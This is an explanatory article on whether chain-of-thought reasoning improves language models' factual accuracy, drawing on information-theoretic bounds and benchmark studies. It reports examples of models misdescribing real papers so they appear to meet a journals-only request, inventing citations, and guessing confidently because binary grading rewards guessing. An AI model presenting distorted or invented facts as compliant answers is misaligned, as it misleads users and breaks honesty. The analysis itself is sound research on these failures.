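# Does chain-of-thought reasoning make a language model's facts more accurate when its knowledge cannot meet the request?

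## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on a very large body of writing. The model retains many facts from training, and when people ask for a date, a name or a reading list, it answers from memory. Chain-of-thought is text that a model writes while working toward its final answer. It has made models much more accurate at mathematics and programming. Its effect on factual accuracy is harder to settle, especially when a request requires facts the model has not stored. Working step by step can help a model do a long multiplication, but it cannot produce the volume number of a journal article.

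### Five replies to one request

In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked two commercial models for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. One topic was the time-series transformer, which applies the neural-network design behind most language models to forecasting. The word "journal" makes the request hard because computer scientists publish much of their best-known work in conference proceedings, which are peer-reviewed but are not journals. Being a journal article is a constraint, a condition that every item in the answer must meet, and the most famous papers on time-series transformers don't meet it.

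A model can still find items that fit the request. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for interpretable multi-horizon time series forecasting*, by Lim, Arık and colleagues (2021), appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, volume 37, issue 4, pages 1748–1764. An entry with those details is accurate and is what the user wanted.

The other replies go wrong in different ways, and Niimi's collection includes examples of nearly all of them. One model listed the paper on Informer, a forecasting system, and correctly gave its source as the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. This is a constraint violation, a real item described accurately that does not meet the condition. Another entry listed the paper on Autoformer, a similar system. That paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, but the entry gave its source as a real journal, *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and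 Data Engineering*, with a volume, issue and page numbers. This is a distortion, a real item misdescribed so that it appears to comply. Under the topic of knowledge distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), a model listed "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook", supposedly from the journal *IEEE Access*. No such paper exists, so the entry is a fabrication.

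The remaining reply is to abstain, either by declining or by listing the three articles the model has good grounds for and saying it cannot supply seven more. Niimi's prompt did not allow this, because it required ten entries with every field filled in and forbade any text outside the list. How often a model abstains depends partly on whether its instructions allow it, so a low abstention rate under such a prompt is weak evidence of what the same model would do in ordinary conversation.

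These labels are based on comparing an entry with the published record, so they don't identify the cause of an error. A false venue may come from a chain-of-thought that restates the journals-only requirement, or from confusion in what the model stored. The entry looks the same either way. Not every wrong detail is a distortion. "Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks" appeared in a journal in 2023, but one model dated it 2021 and gave the wrong volume. The article meets the constraint with or without the mistake, so this is an ordinary error of detail.

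Much of the literature calls all such failures "hallucination", a term that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses for plausible falsehoods. The Informer entry is not a hallucination under that definition, since everything in it is true, but a user who needs a journal article will still count it as a failure. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether chain-of-thought improved the same list, depending on whether they check that the entries are true or that they meet the request.

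### Answering from memory, with and without chain-of-thought

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its parametric knowledge is the factual information they hold. Older question-answering systems usually received an article containing the answer or searched for one. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) describes a model that receives only the question, and calls this task "closed-book question answering". Closed-book now refers to any test without documents or tools. Many current assistants can search the web for facts that their weights lack, and closed-book tests remove that help to show what the weights alone provide.

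*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a chain of thought as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" leading to the final answer. Researchers then elicited it by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. An instruction to think step by step can have a similar effect. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought by default because their training has rewarded it. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because their answers are easy to check. Factual questions can also be used if someone has compiled them with reliable answers,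 but they have not been the main material for such training. Reasoning habits learned from algebra may or may not help a model recall facts such as the capital of a country.

Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they write, which developers call reasoning effort. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, list GPT-5, o3-mini and Grok-3 mini among the models with this setting. Some models instead have a switch that turns reasoning on or off. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues point out in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) that the switch is useful for experiments because the weights, and therefore the stored facts, are the same in both modes. If an experiment compares two different models, one built for reasoning and one not, they may have learned different things.

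### What the model has stored

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer to a factual question. The fact may be missing from the weights, or it may be there and out of reach, and a bare score cannot distinguish the two cases. An answer can be in any of four states:

- Encoded and easily recalled: Albert Einstein's birthday, which the training text repeats many times.
- Encoded but hard to recall: the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may link Oasis to the club when the question starts from Oasis, and fail when it starts from the club.
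- Not stored, but derivable from other stored facts: the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", by way of John Lennon to Yoko Ono.
- Neither stored nor derivable: the birthday of a private person whom the training text never mentions.

The Oasis example belongs to Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, who devised a way to tell missing facts from inaccessible ones without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and asked it either to continue the sentence or to answer a question about it. They sampled eight responses to every question and graded them, and the score for a question was

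correct responses ÷ (correct responses + incorrect responses).

A fact counts as encoded if the score exceeds one half on at least one of these two tasks. To count as known, it must score above one half on each of four questions that the model answers without the article's text. Two of these questions run in the article's direction and two in reverse, with two phrasings for each direction. The second test is stricter because a single success under favourable conditions shows that the fact is somewhere in the weights, whereas usable knowledge ought to survive a change of wording or direction. Recall here means the step from encoded to known.

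The test for encoding always runs without chain-of-thought, because with it a model might infer the right answer or make an educated guess, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that the weights contain the fact. The test is still better at showing that a fact is present than that it is absent, since a model that fails both tasks may have the fact in a form that neither task brings out. Calderon and colleagues allow for this in a category called "inference without encoding", which covers facts that fail the encoding test but that the model gets right with chain-of-thought. The category includes true derivations, lucky guesses and stored facts that the test missed.

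Derivable answers can be hard to separate both from stored answers and from answers a model fails to reach. A model asked who married the singer of "Imagine" could have stored the whole answer if its training data included a sentence saying that Yoko Ono did. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by training models on invented people. If Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in Showing, and no document says where Russ's wife was born, a correct answer to that question has to come from combining two facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that store each fact correctly but often fail to combine them.

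Some questions are hard to classify as derivation or recall. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for the tenth king of Nepal, and its chain-of-thought listed the kings in order before it gave the name. They treat this case as recall because the tenth name has to come from memory, even though counting along a list resembles derivation. The question "What was the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry?" is more clearly derivation, because a model with both birth dates can subtract, whether or not it ever read the answer.

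### Constraints, and requests that nothing satisfies

For lists, the model must decide whether each item belongs, so the state of the item is not all that matters. *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) tests this with about 13,000 queries. Each query names an author and sets one or two conditions on the books, such as a request for everything Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980.

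Some of their conditions concern only the title, such as its first or last letter or the number of words in it. *Song of Solomon* begins with S and has three words, and anyone can verify both by looking at the title. This kind of check is harder for language models than for people, because the models process text in chunks that can be several letters long. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. A reasoning model they tested counted the Ds correctly by spelling the word out in its chain-of-thought. The prompt already contained everything needed for the check, and spelling the word out put it in a usable form.

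The title *Song of Solomon* does not show that the novel came out in 1977. The model needs a further fact, which may be encoded, hard to recall or missing, and it may well know the title without the date. The journal request is similar, since a paper's title does not show where the paper appeared. But here the answer must also state the venue, which is the detail a reader would use to judge whether the answer complies. The false Autoformer entry therefore looks compliant, and a reader can find the error only by searching for the real paper.

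A few conditions fall in between. Abdin and colleagues also asked for titles that contain, or do not contain, the name of a person or a city. The evidence is in the title, but the model must recognise that Solomon is a person's name, or that another word is the name of a city. To make the answer key, the researchers used name-recognition software and a database of cities with more than a thousand inhabitants.

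A constraint can go unmet in two senses. The first is that nothing in the world satisfies it. Toni Morrison published no book in the 1970s whose title begins with X, so the correct answer to a request for one is that there are none. Abdin and colleagues deliberately included queries of this type, and about 8 per cent of their single-condition queries match no book in their data. The data may omit some books, but an empty list is meant to be the right answer to these queries.

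The request for journal articles on time-series transformers is unmet, if at all, only in relation to a particular model. The article by Lim and colleagues shows that compliant items exist. A model that cannot name ten lacks the knowledge, and a better-informed one might manage it. The fitting reply here is different from the one to the Morrison query. "There are none" would be false, and the model should list what it can and admit that the list is short. (The word "famous" muddies things a little, since ten journal articles may exist without ten famous ones.)

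The two situations are hard for the model to tell apart. Failing to recall an example is poor evidence that none exists, unless the model has good reason to think its knowledge of the subject is complete, as it might for the novels of a famous author. Researchers studying the output face a similar problem. A model that fails to list an article that meets the request may never have stored it, or may have stored it and failed to recall it, and extra chain-of-thought might help only in the second case. Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding could separate the two cases if the experimenter ran it on the articles that should have been on the list.

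### Scoring the answers

Several experiments use SimpleQA instead of lists. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe this set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They wrote the questions to be difficult for the models of the time and graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions after removing duplicates and faulty answers, for use without search or other tools.

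The "not attempted" grade records when a model abstains, but it also makes error rates easy to misread. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right, while another gets 30 right and 20 wrong and leaves 50 unanswered. The wrong-answer rate, which is the share of all questions answered wrongly, is 60 per cent for the first model and 20 per cent for the second. Among attempted questions only, the shares are 60 and 40 per cent. The first model has the higher accuracy, 40 per cent against 30, even though it gives three times as many wrong answers.

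For lists, Abdin and colleagues also score completeness, the share of the correct items that the list contains. Without this measure, a list could score well while missing most of the right answers, as long as every item in it was true and compliant. For example, a model can avoid false answers by naming only the one Morrison novel it is sure of, but its list will then score low on completeness.

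## What extra reasoning can and cannot add in theory

When a model answers from memory, its chain-of-thought draws only on the question and the weights. If neither contains any trace of a fact, writing more text can produce the right answer only by luck. The study of test-time scaling that listed GPT-5 and o3-mini among the models with a reasoning-effort setting also formalizes this intuition as a theorem. Test-time scaling means spending more computation when the model answers, usually by letting it write for longer.

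### From the truth to the answer

The theorem is easiest to follow for arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out. In Kalai and colleagues' model of these facts, each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen at random, with equal odds for each answer and independently of every other question. Birthdays come close to this, since memorising a million of them doesn't help anyone guess a stranger's.

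Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the answer *A* at the start, and *H*(*A* | *B*) is what remains after seeing *B*, then

*I*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *B*).

If *m* answers are equally likely, the starting uncertainty is log₂ *m* bits, and each bit of information halves the number of candidates. A birthday has 365 possible answers (leaving out 29 February), or about 8.5 bits of uncertainty. Learning that someone was born in the first half of the year removes about one bit.

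Four things then form a chain: the correct answer *A*, the trained model *M*, the transcript *T* of everything the model writes along the way, and the final answer *R*. The truth affects the weights because people wrote it down and training used their text. After training it has no further influence. Each new piece of the transcript depends on the question, the text so far, the weights and chance. Multiplying the probabilities of all the pieces gives the probability of the whole transcript, and for given weights that number is the same whichever answer happens to be true. Under this condition a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, applies at each link:

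*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*),

where every term takes the question as given. The final answer cannot carry more information about the truth than the transcript does, and the transcript cannot carry more than the weights do. The length of the transcript doesn't matter. Nor does it help to draw many answers and take a vote, because all of them come from the same weights. A search engine does change things, since its results reach the transcript without passing through the weights.

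Two other papers make the same argument. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) concerns tutoring software that has to infer a pupil's misconception in algebra. It proves that a chain-of-thought generated from the first problem and response alone adds no information about the misconception, whereas the pupil's working or a further response can add some. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to context that is missing from the input, and derives an upper limit on reliability that holds for every possible model. The same reasoning applies to closed-book questions about arbitrary facts, except that the information is missing from the weights rather than the input.

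The number of bits is a property of a class of questions, such as the birthdays of people whom the training text mentions once. Nobody can determine it for a single question by examining a model, so the theorem is easier to use for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

### A birthday with 365 possible answers

Fano's inequality converts missing bits into errors. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) sets out the proof, which splits the uncertainty left after the final answer into two parts. One part is whether the answer is wrong, which is worth at most one bit. The other arises only if it is wrong, and is the question of which remaining candidate is right, worth at most about log₂ *m* bits. Rearranging gives a minimum error rate:

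error ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) ÷ log₂ *m*,

where *I* is the information in the weights. For a birthday, log₂ *m* is 8.51. With 0 bits in the weights, error is at least 1 − 1 ÷ 8.51, or about 88 per cent. With 4 bits it is at least 1 − 5 ÷ 8.51, or about 41 per cent.

The bound is loose. A model with no information that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7 per cent of the time. With partial information the gap can be much wider, because the same number of bits can take quite different forms:

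| What the weights hold | Bits | Minimum error from the bound | Error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 88% | 99.7% |
| The month of birth | 3.6 | 46% | 97% |
| A range of 23 dates | 4.0 | 41% | 96% |
| The exact date for 47% of people, nothing for the rest | 4.0 | 41% | 53% |
| The exact date for everyone | 8.5 | 0% | 0% |

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) explains the gap using a slightly fuller version of the inequality, which gives exactly 99.7 per cent for the first row. This version is exact when the model is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer it gives and, when it is wrong, every other candidate is equally likely to be correct. The range of 23 dates violates the second condition, because the true date is always close to the wrong guess. The fourth row violates the first condition if the model's output shows which dates it has stored and which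 it is guessing.

All these figures count an abstention as an error, so they limit accuracy but do not fix the wrong-answer rate, which equals the share of questions answered minus the share answered correctly. If a model has 0 bits about birthdays, the bound limits its accuracy to about 12 per cent, though the true limit is 0.3 per cent. By the bound, a model that answers 90 per cent of such questions must get at least 78 per cent of all questions wrong, while one that always abstains gets none wrong. Longer reasoning raises the wrong-answer rate if it makes a model more willing to answer without adding accuracy, and lowers it if it leads to more admissions of ignorance. The theorem is compatible with either outcome, and experiments on reasoning effort have found both. *Probe Before You Preach* likewise cautions that its result does not imply that chain-of-thought makes a model overconfident,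 which only measurement can settle.

### When computation is what runs short

A question is information-limited when the model's weights contain too little information about the answer, and compute-limited when they contain the information but the model has not yet extracted or used it. Chain-of-thought can improve accuracy only on compute-limited questions.

Mathematics is the clearest compute-limited case. The question alone determines that the product of 4,827 and 369 is 1,781,163, which leaves no uncertainty for the weights to remove, so Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of zero. A model can still get the product wrong because the inequality ignores the computation needed to find it. Writing out the partial products spreads that computation over many steps and keeps the intermediate results where later steps can use them. Some problems remain out of reach even with extra steps,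 such as Kalai and colleagues' example of decrypting a message without the key. The encrypted text may well determine the answer, but no practical amount of computation will find it.

Encoded facts that are hard to recall are also compute-limited, although they look like pure matters of memory. In the Oasis example, the information is in the weights, but a direct question may fail to bring it out. The weights set the same upper limit for a direct answer as for a long chain-of-thought, and the direct answer may fall well short of it. The theorem therefore allows large gains on factual questions. Their size depends on how much of a model's knowledge ordinary answering fails to reach, which experiments can measure by switching reasoning on and off.

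Many questions require both recall and calculation. For the age gap between Watts and Ellen Terry, chain-of-thought can help a model recall the two birth dates if its weights encode them, and can help with the subtraction either way. If one date is missing, careful arithmetic will only produce a wrong answer that looks exact.

### Checking a constraint

When a request includes a constraint, the model must also check each item against it, which may take information that naming the item did not. Checking the first letter of *Song of Solomon* is compute-limited, but checking its publication date is information-limited if the weights hold the title and nothing about the year. A chain-of-thought may still appear to check the date by stating a year and concluding that the book qualifies, but that year is a guess.

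Guesses about whether an item meets a constraint are often right because there are usually only two possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, log₂ *m* is 1, and the simple form of the bound gives a minimum error of zero even when the weights hold no relevant information. Suppose a model has stored the titles of Toni Morrison's eleven novels but none of their dates, and is asked for those published in the 1970s, of which there are three. If it lists all eleven, the list is complete, but eight entries violate the constraint. If it rejects every title, it judges eight of the eleven correctly but returns an empty list. Further reasoning can move the model between these outcomes, but it cannot identify which three novels are from the 1970s.

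The request for ten journal articles also differs because the model chooses the items, whereas the birthday bound assumes a question with one right answer, chosen in advance. The model can therefore limit the list to papers whose venues it has stored, and reasoning could help it do so. If the weights contain the fact that the Informer paper appeared at a conference, a chain-of-thought can recall that fact, compare it with the request and drop the paper. The list would then be shorter and contain fewer errors.

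A model needs no information about the missing articles to admit that its list is short, but it does need to detect that its weights contain no more of them. The data-processing inequality doesn't limit this ability, because it caps only information about the truth. A model with 0 bits of information about a birthday could in principle abstain every time. When models invent answers instead, the reason must lie in how developers train and grade them.

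### Why training favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in autumn, when his birthday falls. They explain such errors separately for each stage of training.

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues relate this to an easier task: sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, given an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. Any language model can do the sorting if it accepts statements to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. If a model cannot tell true from false in this way, it will also generate falsehoods, and the relationship is roughly

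share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

The exact version subtracts two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid to invalid responses, which is only 1/364 for birthdays because there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns and how often text of that kind occurs. Pretraining keeps miscalibration small, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the model's training loss.

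The training text alone is enough to estimate a model's error rate on arbitrary facts. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample made up of things that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next draw will be something new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20 per cent of the birthday statements in fresh text will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A well-calibrated model produces such statements at about that rate and gets nearly all of them wrong. The formal result subtracts a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* for *N* training examples. That is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and about 1.5 for a hundred million, so the estimate means little for small samples. The estimate does not depend on how well the model remembers the facts seen once, because a model that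 had memorised them all would still err on the unseen ones.

This result applies to models that have only been pretrained, and it doesn't make errors unavoidable. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood, though its output would be a poor match for ordinary text. Post-training could push a model towards abstaining in this way, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

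Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. In a summary for OpenAI, they accept that some questions will stay unanswerable whatever a model's size, search or reasoning ability, but say models can still avoid errors by abstaining.

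Their account is relevant to chain-of-thought because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also checks only the final answer. If the checker gives no reward for abstaining, training on factual questions rewards a model for ending its reasoning with its best guess, even when the reasoning has produced nothing useful. This is an inference from the incentives, and the strength of the effect in any given model depends on rewards that developers seldom publish.

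### Facts that bear on one another

The weakest assumption in this argument is that facts are independent. The argument needs it to get from "the training text never stated this fact" to "the weights hold 0 bits about it", although the data-processing inequality holds without it. If the text never gives a woman's birthday but does give her twin brother's, the weights may hold all 8.5 bits, and a chain-of-thought that recalls his birthday can produce hers. Most facts that interest users are connected to other facts in this way, though more weakly. A paper on time-series transformers must date from 2017 or later, because the transformer was introduced that year, and a novelist's career limits the years in which an undated novel could have appeared. A theory that treats facts as arbitrary therefore underestimates what reasoning can add, because a fact that no document states may still be derivable.

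*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which gives an earlier version of the argument, loosens the assumption somewhat. Its result still holds when facts partly depend on one another (nobody eats lunch in a thousand places on one day, for example), as long as no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. The paper also distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as sums, which follow rules that a model can learn. There is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts.

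More surprisingly, Kalai and Vempala's argument from facts seen once also predicts few invented references to books and articles. Publications are meant to attract attention, and even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes, so few references should occur only once in the training text. Yet Niimi's models did invent articles. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the weights must store a great deal besides article titles. A fact can therefore appear often in the training text and still be missing from the weights, in which case a question about it is information-limited.

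The assumption that all answers are equally likely also often fails, and a blind guess is then more accurate. Suppose a question has 365 possible answers but one of them is correct 90 per cent of the time. Always giving that answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The starting uncertainty is only about 1.3 bits, and the general form of Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of about 4 per cent. Chain-of-thought may find the likeliest answer even if the model has stored nothing about the particular item.

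Journal venues fall between this case and the birthday. A paper's topic makes some journals much more likely than others, so a model that doesn't know the venue can still narrow it to a few plausible journals, much as the 23-date range narrows a birthday. A guess from that shortlist fits the subject but is still likely to be wrong, and adding a volume, issue and page numbers makes an error more likely.

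## Chain-of-thought on mathematical tasks and on knowledge tasks compared

If chain-of-thought helps only when a model has the information but needs more computation to use it, the gains should be large in mathematics and small on questions of fact. Published comparisons mostly show this pattern. But few of their knowledge tests resemble a request to answer from memory, so the size of the gain is less certain for facts than for mathematics.

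### The 2024 baseline

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest early comparison. Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answering, in which the model answers immediately. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Each comparison gave the same model the same test under both kinds of prompt. If a paper tried several prompts, they used the best one of each kind. They excluded models fine-tuned on chain-of-thought, methods that query a model repeatedly, and systems with tools.

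Sprague and colleagues then sorted the tests into 14 types. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, which a program could solve by following a procedure (sorting words, for example). The gain was 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all the other types together, accuracy was 56.8 per cent with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without. They do not count this 0.7-point difference as a win, because chain-of-thought uses more computation, and a fair test would let direct answering use the same amount.

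They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, with the same kinds of prompt throughout. Averaged over the models, accuracy was:

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (inference in everyday language) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
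| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The gains on single mathematical datasets can be much larger. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, chain-of-thought raised the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 18.5 to 85.4 per cent. In the last three rows, the gains for 59 of 182 model-dataset pairs passed a strict significance test. Of those 59 pairs, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, which consist of multiple-choice exam questions.

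StrategyQA, which Sprague and colleagues class as commonsense, is another of the few datasets with a consistent gain. It asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that a model can answer by combining stored facts. Average accuracy rose from about 69 to 73 per cent with chain-of-thought, although three of the stronger models, including GPT-4o, did slightly worse.

### Where the equals sign appears

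MMLU covers subjects from elementary mathematics to medical genetics, so its average score mixes calculation with knowledge. Sprague and colleagues looked for a way to tell which individual questions chain-of-thought helped with, and the best indicator they found was an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Averaged over the 14 models, chain-of-thought adds 3.6 points on MMLU. About a tenth of MMLU questions have an equals sign, and these questions contribute just over 2 of those points, while the rest contribute about 1.5. The gain is therefore roughly 20 points on questions with an equals sign and under 2 on the others. On MMLU Pro, where about 42 per cent of questions have an equals sign, the corresponding gains are about 25 points and a little over 2.

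The share of the MMLU gain that comes from these questions varies widely by model, from 10 per cent for Llama 2 7B to 100 per cent for Qwen 2 7B, and averages a little over half. The paper's headline figure, as much as 95 per cent, is near the top of that range. On MMLU Pro, the share is close to 90 per cent.

The test checks the response as well as the question, so it identifies questions in any subject on which the model wrote an equation. Many of the business questions on which chain-of-thought helped involved calculation. On the remaining questions, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when chain-of-thought would help. Better recall could account for some of the small gain on those questions, but the experiment cannot separate it from better elimination of wrong options.

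### Planning a calculation and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues divided problem-solving into two stages to find out why mathematics gains so much from chain-of-thought. Planning turns the question into a formal expression, and execution computes the result. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20 per cent. Planning gives the expression 48 ÷ 1.2, and execution gives 40.

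They had models write the plan as a short Python program, then varied who carried it out. The model could answer immediately after writing the plan, work through the plan step by step, or hand it to a Python interpreter. Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows on GSM8K and on GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no plan | 20.1% | 4.4% |
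| Plan, then immediate answer | 19.6% | 5.5% |
| Plan, then step-by-step working | 78.7% | 32.4% |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 86.4% | 32.4% |
| Plan, then Python | 80.3% | 57.9% |

Writing a plan hardly helped the model unless it also wrote out the working, so most of the gain comes from executing the plan. Python did much better than chain-of-thought when the numbers were large, but on ordinary GSM8K it was no better for three of the four models tested. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the five methods differed little.

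A question about an article's volume number involves recall and no calculation, which helps explain the weak results on factual questions.

### What the pooled results leave open

Sprague and colleagues' survey of published papers combines different models, prompts and datasets, and its averages depend on what researchers chose to test. Their own experiments control for this. A more important limit for factual accuracy is that neither the survey nor the experiments measure how well a model produces a fact from memory without answer choices. All four knowledge datasets in the experiments are multiple choice, and the survey's "encyclopedic knowledge" tests mostly supplied documents.

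Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. A model that could not state when *Song of Solomon* came out might still pick 1977 from four dates, especially if it could rule out the other three. A four-option question starts with at most 2 bits of uncertainty, against 8.5 for a birthday, and blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. Multiple-choice tests may make chain-of-thought look more useful than it is, because it can eliminate options, or less useful, because direct answers already score highly. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most models scored above 90 per cent without chain-of-thought, which left little room for improvement.

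Multiple-choice tests also require a model to pick an answer rather than say it doesn't know, so its wrong-answer rate is always 100% minus its accuracy. These experiments therefore cannot show whether chain-of-thought makes a model more or less willing to guess.

All 14 models were ordinary chat models prompted to write out their steps. Reasoning models are trained to do this, and they write far more.

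### Models trained to reason

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) compared five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, with four conventional ones. The tests covered mathematics, scheduling, route-finding, logic puzzles and spatial problems, and the reasoning models' advantage varied greatly between them. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, o3-mini averaged 78 per cent and GPT-4o 7 per cent. Only GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts, relied heavily on specialist knowledge. The paper used a harder subset of 198 GPQA questions.

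The GPQA results by subject show the same contrast as the split between questions with and without an equals sign. In physics, the five reasoning models averaged about 91 per cent and the conventional models 64, a gain of about 27 points. The gain was about 17 points in chemistry (62 against 45) and 15 in biology (67 against 52). Balachandran and colleagues suggest that the physics problems need several simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge. They did not test this explanation, and biology had only 19 questions. The two groups of models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so some of the gain in every subject may come from newer training data.

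The model o3-mini scored 66 per cent in chemistry and 92 per cent in physics, even though it reasoned at greater length in chemistry, using about 11,100 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per problem against 3,300 in physics. The extra length probably reflects the difficulty of the questions, since models write more when they fail to settle on an answer.

Another of their GPQA results is weaker than it looks. They counted a question as solved if any of five attempts was right, and GPT-4o then reached 74 per cent, within four points of the best reasoning model's average for a single attempt. They infer that a conventional model with a good checker could nearly match a reasoning model. But GPQA questions have four options, and five random guesses would include the right answer on 76 per cent of them, so on a multiple-choice test this measure gives almost no information about what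 a model knows.

The earlier runs also had a problem with GPQA, which Sprague and colleagues included among their mathematical datasets. All 14 models scored between 18 and 28 per cent on it with either prompt, which is about what guessing gives. One release of GPT-4o scored 24 per cent in those runs with chain-of-thought, but 48 per cent in the Microsoft tests, which used the harder subset. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the questions were presented or graded. Without GPQA, the average mathematical gain in the 2024 runs rises from about 28 points to 37, so the contrast with knowledge tasks was probably larger than reported.

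*Think or Not?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning on and off, which avoids comparing different models. Reasoning raised its score from 68.0 to 81.1 per cent on MMLU Pro and from 81.0 to 83.9 on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge. Even with reasoning off, the model wrote about 200 tokens per question on MMLU Pro and 100 on CommonsenseQA, so the test compares long working with short. On CommonsenseQA, a variant that cut the reasoning to about 85 tokens did as well as the full version, which used nearly 450.

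*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured the gain from reasoning in 13 subject areas of MMLU. Mathematics was among the three subjects with the largest gains for all 15 models ranked, physics for 14, and chemistry for 12. The paper attributes the errors in knowledge-heavy subjects to missing knowledge. Chemistry's large gain seems to conflict with the GPQA result, but MMLU's chemistry questions are easier and many need only a calculation.

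Chain-of-thought does not always help with symbolic tasks either, even when they have an exact procedure. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. Turning reasoning on made Qwen3.6-27B worse at palindromes and left Gemma4-31B almost unchanged on four tasks where it was already close to perfect.

Models often reason even when it doesn't help. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that mathematical symbols in a prompt led to longer reasoning regardless of the question's difficulty, and that each additional answer option added about 42 tokens. Its test for unnecessary reasoning covers 72 domains. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes these as domains where reasoning gives little or no benefit, includes simple factual retrieval among them, and warns that accuracy may even fall. Because the domains all share this low benefit,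 the benchmark cannot show how common such questions are in ordinary use.

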